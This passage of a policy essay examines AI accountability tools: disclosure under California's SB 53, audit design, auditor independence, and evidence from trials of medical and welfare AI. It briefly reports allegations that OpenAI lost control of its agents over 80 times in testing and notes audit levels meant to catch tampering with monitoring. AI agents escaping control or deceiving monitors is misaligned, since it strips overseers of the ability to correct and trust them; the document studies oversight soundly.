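At a hearing on 10 August, an official from that office confirmed that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If she couldn't tell, an ordinary reader of the published frameworks is unlikely to be able to.

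Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law, SB 53, with its latest model release. OpenAI denied the accusation. The group could publish its complaint, but it could not sue under SB 53.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August. He subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The cover of the complaint cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The unfair-competition law also lets the state sue over breaches of other laws, so SB 53 could still matter in the case.

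The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman called the company's response to the problem "extensive and transparent" and said that the suit singled the company out for something every major lab had found.

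If the state wins, the consequences could be much larger than a fine under SB 53, because the state is also asking for an injunction, a court order that could change how OpenAI tests its models. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### A review whose rules are secret

Governments that review AI models can be secretive too. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before wider release. Under this framework, companies give the government early access to their models, but the government kept the framework confidential.

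On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for security, but they wanted to see its standards, requirements and process. They warned that a framework shared only with the largest companies could disadvantage smaller developers and help the large ones shape the rules in their favour. They also argued that Congress needs to see the framework before writing laws on the same subject.

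The letter seems right about this. A developer that passes the review may well deserve more trust, but outsiders can't tell how much. With the invented figures from earlier, a developer that passed a strict audit had an 82 percent chance of being careful, compared with 54 percent for one that passed a lenient audit. Someone who thinks a secret review is equally likely to be strict or lenient should put the chance at about 65 percent. Publishing the standards would let people tell whether the review is strict or lenient without revealing any model's weaknesses.

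### Disclosure as the start of other checks

Defenders of disclosure can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that every other check depends on it. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, makes a version of this argument. Lawmakers risk locking in bad rules if they act too early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure gives them evidence for better rules, and government bodies can then check what companies claim. The report calls SB 53 a "critical first step" and recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models and ensure it learns of serious incidents.

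The Hugging Face case supports this reply. Hugging Face published an account of the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI disclosed its own part within days, and the investigation and lawsuit followed. The state could also challenge OpenAI's public assurances. It would have been harder to accuse a company of misleading anyone if it had never described its safeguards. This is a good reason to require companies to make specific statements as well as to punish false ones.

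But the facts do not all have to be public. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details should stay confidential and that outsiders should examine them under secure conditions, while the public sees a summary. For a check to work, the right information must reach someone who can act on it, whether that is everyone, as with restaurant grades, or one regulator with the unredacted file.

Brännström and colleagues quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observes that people's other legal rights often determine what transparency has to include. For example, someone with a right to correct errors has to be able to see them. The same reasoning can help decide what an AI developer should publish. If a hospital may cancel its contract when a model's last safety test is more than six months old, the developer has to tell the hospital when each test took place and which version of the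 model it covered. This information would fit on one page, and the hospital could act on it the same day.

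## Audits: access, independence and consequences

When a developer tells a hospital when it last tested its model and which version it tested, the hospital has only the developer's word for both. An independent auditor could check these claims, but an audit report can fail in the same ways as the developer's own statements. It may cover less than its readers assume, it may be wrong, and nobody may act on it.

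An audit distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if the auditor finds serious flaws and reports them. In the invented figures below, half of all developers are careless, each careless developer has one serious flaw, and careful developers pass 90 percent of the time.

| Chance that the auditor finds the flaw | Chance that the auditor reports a flaw it has found | Careless developers that pass | Chance that a developer that passes is careful |
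| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 19% | 83% |
| 50% | 90% | 55% | 62% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% | 62% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 55% |

What the auditor is allowed to see largely determines the first column, and who chooses and pays the auditor affects the second. A perfect report may still change nothing if no one has to respond to it.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to choose and pay auditors comes from a two-year experiment involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's environmental regulator and describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

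Since 1996, factories likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit. Each factory hired its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent the results to the regulator. The regulator recertified auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Auditors and factories both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, or about 200 dollars. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

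Duflo and colleagues randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group of 240 kept the old system, while four things changed for the other 233.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant no longer paid.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
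- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Towards the end of the experiment, the engineers also backchecked plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93 percent of those plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the backchecks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the backcheck readings, so the auditors seem to have made up numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

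The next table covers all the air and water pollutants. Its last two rows are calculated from the published results, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty.

| | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Chance that an auditor passed a reading that was over the limit | 65% | 14% |
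| Chance that a reading was within the limit if the auditor said so | 66% | 92% |

Under the old system, auditors' reports were barely more accurate than guesses. The new system reduced false passes by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more honestly on plants that had not chosen it. The improvement therefore came from the new arrangement, not from better auditors joining it.

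Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk from an accurate report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Some false reporting continued, and about 30 percent of plants filed no report in a given year under either system.

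Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would be easy to copy for AI audits. Some parts of an audit would also be easy to backcheck, since a second evaluator can rerun the same test on the same model. It would be harder to backcheck a judgment about whether a company's safeguards are adequate for its next model, because two honest and competent auditors might disagree. Paying auditors to agree on such judgments could discourage one who has noticed something new from reporting it.

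### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City became the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen applicants or choose people for promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

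For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants a few months after the law took effect. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether this applies, so two could use the same software and only one would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website may also have no such tool, or may have put the report somewhere hard to find. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't, which is the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title. As in Grossman and Milgrom's argument, a missing audit counts against an employer only if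 there is no innocent explanation for it.

Nearly all the published audits showed every group above 80 percent, and US hiring guidelines treat anything lower as a warning sign. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have kept them private. Employers have a financial reason to withhold bad results, because failing to publish risks a fine of at most 1,500 dollars a day, or 547,500 dollars a year, while publishing them could help applicants win a much more expensive discrimination case. The law sets no minimum score, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool unless another law prohibits it.

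The auditors also had trouble getting access. Most employers rent their tools from software companies, so employers and their auditors usually can't see the training data or how the tools work internally. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In some circumstances, an audit may use data from other organisations that use the same tool.

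Pooling data from several employers can hide discrimination. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each has 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 50 men and 47 women. At the tenth, it selects 50 men and 30 women, so women there succeed only 60 percent as often as men. In the pooled data, the tool selects 500 men and 453 women, a ratio of 91 percent. The tenth employer could publish that figure, and its female applicants would have no way to see the problem.

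In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, an elected official who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer protection agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The agency relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency.

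The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It will train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. That should help with the audits employers publish, but employers will still decide whether they need an audit.

### How much an auditor may see

An auditor has far more to examine at a frontier developer than in a hiring tool. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Many of the contributors work for organisations that evaluate models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and these organisations would presumably get more work if companies adopted the proposal.

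| Level | Duration | What auditors may see or do | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system, with its filters on or off; see some internal documents | Abilities that only skilled testers would bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Several months or more | See part of the inner workings of several systems, test logs and decision records; interview staff | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
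| 3, high | Several years | See the inner workings of every model; examine any system or decision; monitor continuously | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Use several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

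Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

A pass at level 1 can therefore be decent evidence that the developer hasn't overlooked an obvious danger, because the auditor would have a good chance of finding it. But it is little evidence that the developer isn't hiding a dangerous model from the auditor, because a developer that was would pass about as often as an honest one, which is a likelihood ratio close to 1. At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the company's tests and ask staff how they made decisions, so they can catch a company that published only its best results, but they still assume that nobody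 is systematically deceiving them. Only level 4 is meant to withstand a company with plenty of money and a strong motive to cheat.

Auditors can also go wrong by examining too little of the company. A developer's flagship model may be well controlled while a version with fewer safeguards runs on its internal network. Its public service may have strong filters while its model weights are easy to steal, and a thief could run the model without those filters. In both cases a favourable report on the flagship would be true, but readers would be wrong to apply it to the whole company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

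Reports also go out of date, since a developer can give a model a new tool or loosen a filter the day after the auditors leave. Under the proposal, each report would state which version and settings it covers, and the certificate would lapse after a significant change. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as significant.

Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. Even an audit that cost 5 million dollars a year would take only 0.025 percent of the revenue of a developer with sales of 20 billion, but auditors who can see a model's weights could leak them. Companies considering a merger already handle similar risks by letting a separate team study confidential files in an isolated "clean room". AI auditors could work the same way on the developer's premises, and hardware attestation could let them run tests without either side seeing the other's secrets. Brundage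 and colleagues think auditors should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving none, because the auditor can't get anything done. He also wants an audit team to include someone with the right skills for each role on the development team, since otherwise nobody can properly examine that part of the work.

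### What companies do about bad findings

Even without full audits, outside evaluators already find much that companies could act on. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues examined whether companies act on such findings. They collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

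Of the 211, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86 percent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and said that it was responding to the finding.

A company would therefore count as not having responded if it fixed a problem without announcing it, or announced the fix without mentioning the evaluator. Security can be a good reason for keeping quiet, and some findings may have been mistaken. If companies had privately dealt with half of the 154, the share without any response would fall to 43 percent. But outsiders can't tell whether the true share is closer to 86 percent or to zero, so they can't credit the companies that quietly repair their models or blame those that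 ignore evaluators.

The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings in some way, but had taken binding action in only one case. In Bovens's terms, the evaluators could question the companies and pass judgement on them, but hardly anyone imposed consequences. The Gujarat regulator, by contrast, could impose them by cutting off a factory's electricity.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. A simple rule could require a developer to answer every significant finding within 60 days, either publicly or, if the details are dangerous, in a confidential reply to a regulator. The developer could dispute the finding in its answer.

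### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow down the improvement of its models. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies so that outsiders could verify a slowdown. Anthropic would give them about as much access as its own risk teams have and let them publish what they found. Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that the access is meant to be permanent.

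An evaluator who works inside the company could notice things that a visitor would not, such as a test that staff dropped because a release was late. But Chiodo worries that evaluators who work alongside employees and socialise with them will become their friends and find it difficult to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

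Auditors can be compromised even when they are kept at a distance. The auditors in Gujarat visited each factory for about a day, three times a year, and still filed false reports for the factories that paid them. An embedded evaluator could face pressure from both money and friendship. A company could reduce the pressure from friendship by replacing its embedded evaluators every year or two, or by having a team that has never worked there repeat some of their tests. However, each new group of embedded evaluators would need months to learn how the company works.

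Redaction is the other point of dispute. Under Amodei's plan, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already lost on safety. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial, not technical.

Chiodo's position seems too strong, since a report that explained how to steal a model's weights would be dangerous. But Edwards's worry is justified as long as the company decides what to remove, because readers can't check whether a blacked-out paragraph contained a security secret or something embarrassing. The Court of Justice of the European Union faced a similar problem when Dun & Bradstreet claimed trade secrecy, and it let an authority or a court see everything and decide. Brundage and colleagues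 suggest that an arbitrator should settle disputes over redactions, at least until a standards body can do so.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raised a more basic objection to the plan. He welcomed Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's commercial interests don't make the evaluators' findings less reliable, but the company chose the terms of their access and could presumably change them. The plan also doesn't oblige a less careful competitor to admit evaluators.

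### Who counts as independent

Stan reports that the six companies in the White House accord are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. A developer could therefore hire the firm that helped design its safety controls and ask it to assess a few of them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules about who may provide it, but her description of the gap is accurate.

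*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations mentioned in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its tests. Developers had carried out 68 percent of them internally. The rest came from a small group of outside organisations that worked for several developers, and some received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provided much of the funding, so two evaluators that agree may be less independent of each other than they look.

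A contract can guarantee that an auditor is paid regardless of what it finds. Brundage and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient, because the auditor may still want the company to hire it again. Rules in other fields often treat an auditor's independence as threatened when one client provides more than 10 or 15 percent of its income. A firm that audited only the six companies in the accord, for equal fees, would get about 17 percent of its income from each, so it would need other clients to stay below either limit.

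Expertise can also bring a conflict of interest, because many of the people who understand frontier models best own shares in the companies that make them. Excluding all of these people might leave audit firms with too few staff, but if firms accepted them all, some auditors would lose money by reporting a serious flaw. Brundage and colleagues suggest that nobody with shares in a company should lead its audit, and that other team members should disclose any they hold. This is a sensible compromise, although a technical specialist with shares could still do most of the work under an independent leader who signs the report.

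Desai argues that technical evaluators and traditional auditors each know only part of the job. Evaluators understand how a model might fail, while auditors know how to gather evidence about a company's internal controls. Accreditation could set minimum qualifications for both, and Brundage and colleagues propose several grades of certificate, with specialities such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They would still let people without a certificate do limited technical work, which seems wise because academics and small non-profit groups have found many of the known flaws in AI models, and an expensive certificate could keep them out.

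### Who checks the auditors

American accounting faced a similar crisis after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor had approved its misleading accounts. In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers and inspects auditors and can fine them or bar them from the work. Companies continued to pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US financial regulator had wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require it.

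Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would set standards, which a government would have to approve, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To check an audit's quality, the body could give a second auditor the same access and have them repeat the work, much like a backcheck. The proposal guards against political influence by letting several governments appoint board members, and against industry influence by giving a significant share of the seats to people from outside AI and auditing. Auditors would also need some legal protection, since a developer could sue a much smaller audit firm over an honest report that hurt the developer's share price.

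The proposal puts less weight on changing who pays, although it calls for research into alternatives and, at level 3, would forbid the audited company from paying its auditor. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this change should come sooner. Vinh Nguyen's plan goes further, because one of the two bodies he proposes would distribute the reviewers' funding. A central fund would also be easy to set up for six companies. Each could contribute according to its revenue, and the body running the fund could assign auditors by lot from a list of qualified firms.

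None of this is yet federal law in the United States. A discussion draft dated 2 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them.

An oversight body would itself need oversight, and so would its overseers, but each layer can be much smaller than the one below. If a second team repeats 20 percent of all audits, a third repeats 20 percent of the second team's work, and so on forever, the checks together cost only a quarter as much as the original audits. Checking only a sample can still deter cheating. If an auditor in Gujarat falsified ten readings, each with a 20 percent chance of a backcheck, there was an 89 percent chance that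 the engineers would repeat at least one.

The layers of auditing can end with a fact that several parties can establish separately, provided those parties don't all gain from the same answer. No one at the top then has to be trusted by everybody. In Gujarat, the fact was how much pollution left a particular chimney, and a dishonest factory would have had to corrupt both an auditor it hadn't chosen and engineers who arrived unannounced. In New York, the Comptroller's staff could expose the city's poor reviews because they could read the same 32 audits. Anyone who doubts the Comptroller can read them too, as long as the employers keep them online.

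Some trust always remains, since the engineers could have been careless and the Comptroller could have a political motive. But it is spread over people who would all have to make the same mistake or tell the same lie for the audit to mislead us.

Checking one AI audit against another works best when the disputed fact can be counted or measured again, such as how many women a hiring tool selected, how many requests a model refused, or how many patients a system misdiagnosed in a field trial. Auditors can't measure the chance that next year's model will help someone build a weapon in the same way. If two auditors agree that the chance is low, they may both be right, or they may have made the same assumption about what the model can't do.

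## Evidence from trials and monitored use

A hospital considering buying an AI system can ask how patients fared when doctors used it elsewhere. Nobody needs to understand how the system works or believe its maker's promises to answer that question. The evidence comes from trials and from monitoring once the system is in general use.

*The Evidence Ladder* (2025) argues that many systems that judge people go into use without evidence from trials or monitored use. People then have to show that a system harmed them, even though its vendor seldom has to show that it works. The paper sorts evidence into five levels.

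| Level | Evidence | What it leaves unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The maker's own tests on selected or historical data | Whether the system works for real people in varied conditions |
| 2 | Simulations, and tests on past cases that the developers held back | Long-term behaviour, side effects and how users adapt |
| 3 | An independent audit or expert review | How the system behaves inside a real institution |
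| 4 | A limited field trial with monitoring and a way to reverse it | Whether the results hold in other places, times and communities |
| 5 | Certification by a regulator or standards body, with continuing review | Nothing listed |

The required level rises with the stakes. A system that recommends products can stay at level 1 or 2, since people can ignore it. A tool that screens job applicants should have an independent audit and a monitored pilot. For welfare eligibility, grading or police alerts, where mistakes are hard to undo, the paper wants a pilot followed by certification. (It lists no gaps at level 5, which seems generous, since a regulator can certify a system on the strength of a poor trial.)

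The levels describe the type of evidence, so a badly designed pilot still counts as level 4. In the paper's example, an employer tries a hiring tool in two business units for six months and pauses it if any group's selection rate falls below an agreed threshold two weeks in a row. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply each week, and the threshold for women is 80 percent of the men's rate. Suppose also that the tool is fair and gives every applicant a 30 percent chance of selection. The women's rate would still fall below the threshold by chance in about 23 percent of weeks, and the employer would have about a two-in-three chance of having to pause the tool at some point in the six months.

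In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) also propose making validation, which means establishing that a system's outputs are reliable and consistent, central to regulation. They would accept some opaque systems that pass, such as a well-tested diagnostic tool. They would consider a transparent system that has not yet passed unsuitable for high-stakes use, though its developers could refine it in a "sandbox", a controlled setting with lighter rules. They want independent bodies to test high-risk systems before and after release, and developers to be liable for failures.

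They also warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and they leave open how far anyone can validate a system that keeps changing. Their scheme treats a system as either valid or not, but a system can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a Swedish trial that compared this with AI-supported reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one method or the other. In the AI group, the system highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists and rated each examination, and the rating determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

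Random assignment made the two groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the method of reading. This holds even if nobody can explain why the AI highlighted a particular shadow, so London has this sort of evidence in mind when he defends accurate but opaque tools.

| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
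| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening or within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), which also reports an earlier analysis in which AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

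The trial mainly compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed later. The researchers had decided beforehand that AI would pass if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher than with standard reading. AI passed, with a rate 12 percent lower (95 percent confidence interval, 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher). This shows that AI was not much worse on this measure, but the interval includes no difference, so the trial does not show that AI prevented interval cancers. Even so, ecancer presents the 12 percent as a reduction. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 cancers per 1,000 women, or about one woman in 5,000.

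The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, yet only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Even if 93 had appeared afterwards in both groups, the AI group's share would have been 78.4 percent. AI may have found some cancers years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives. It may also have found some that would never have done any harm, in which case the women went through treatment they didn't need.

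*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* favours the first explanation, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next rounds of screening should provide better evidence, since radiologists should find fewer cancers in the group screened with AI if it found them early.

The result comes from radiologists, most of them fairly experienced, working with one AI system and one type of mammography machine in one country. The researchers did not collect data on race or ethnicity. Few uses of AI have evidence even this good. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence of benefit in medicine comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, which both have randomised trials.

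### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model in 2018 that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

External validation means testing a system on people, places or periods other than those used to develop it, preferably by someone other than its maker. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested one such system on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with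 sepsis, or 67 percent, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Patients with sepsis were about twice as likely to trigger an alert as those without, so an alert raised the probability of sepsis only from 7 to 12 percent.

Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic based its figures on the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated each one from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors recognised, at about the time they recognised it, but hospitals needed help with the cases that doctors were missing. Of the 2,552 patients, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

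Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that addressed several of these problems. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems on 227,091 visits and stays. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported, and beat the first version at every site. External validation can therefore support a developer's figures, and criticism of the first version seems to have led to a better product.

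Hospitals still had to adjust and monitor the new version after installing it. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 on the model's 100-point scale, while Emory in Georgia could set it at 37. At those settings, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count, which excluded 30 percent of Michigan's sepsis cases from the test. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

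How well the model appears to perform can depend as much on the measure as on the hospital. The new version produces a score every 15 minutes, and studies usually judge it by the highest score in each stay. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that it achieved 0.86 on that basis at three hospitals around Boston. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, as a doctor would see them, the figure fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

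Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after each one, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. In Tuttle's data, muting lowered the score to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced useful later alerts. Unlike the four hospitals in the other study, these hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own patients, so tuning might have improved their results.

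*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined 22 studies of Epic's tools. Three models did worse than Epic had reported, including the first sepsis model and an index meant to guide end-of-life care, which scored 0.76 against Epic's 0.89. A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate scored 0.79, almost the same as Epic's 0.80. Results also varied between hospitals. In one study of nine hospitals, the first sepsis model's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A buyer therefore has good reason to run its own test, even if the published average is good.

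### Amsterdam's pilot

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* points out that Amsterdam did almost everything that advocates of responsible AI recommend. The city chose a readable model, tested it for bias and consulted widely. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte both approved the project. A council that included welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, but in March 2022 the council called for the experiment to stop. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers, but when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it, the model was no better than caseworkers at picking the ones worth investigating.

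The training data explain part of this failure. The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations, more than half of which were warranted, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. When fewer applications are faulty, a smaller share of a model's flags are right. Suppose a model catches 80 percent of faulty applications and wrongly flags 20 percent of sound ones. If 500 of 1,000 applications are faulty, it flags 400 correctly and 100 wrongly, so 80 percent of its flags are right. If only 70 are faulty, it flags 56 correctly and 186 wrongly, so 23 percent are right. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess of flags with a higher threshold, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

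The pilot was also small for a test of fairness. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, but that gap could have arisen by chance. Suppose there were 800 applicants of each sex, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. A model that treated both sexes equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted another 12 months of testing.

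The city was still right to stop using the model, even without proof of discrimination. It needed a reason to expose people to investigations based on the model's output, and it had none because the model chose no better than the staff.

Whether the model was biased also depended on the measure. These are the figures for the city's first version, before engineers reweighted the data.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
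| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. When the true rate of faulty applications differs between groups, no realistic model can equalise all of these measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants that the model wrongly flagged, because the harm comes from wrongful investigations. That choice is defensible, but whoever runs a trial should choose the measure before seeing the results, since otherwise they can pick whichever one looks best.

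The sources disagree about whether the pilot had a comparison group. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a caseworker reviewed the same applications as the model, while Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the pilot lacked the comparison group that made the Swedish trial convincing. The city could have created one by randomly assigning each application to the model or a caseworker for screening.

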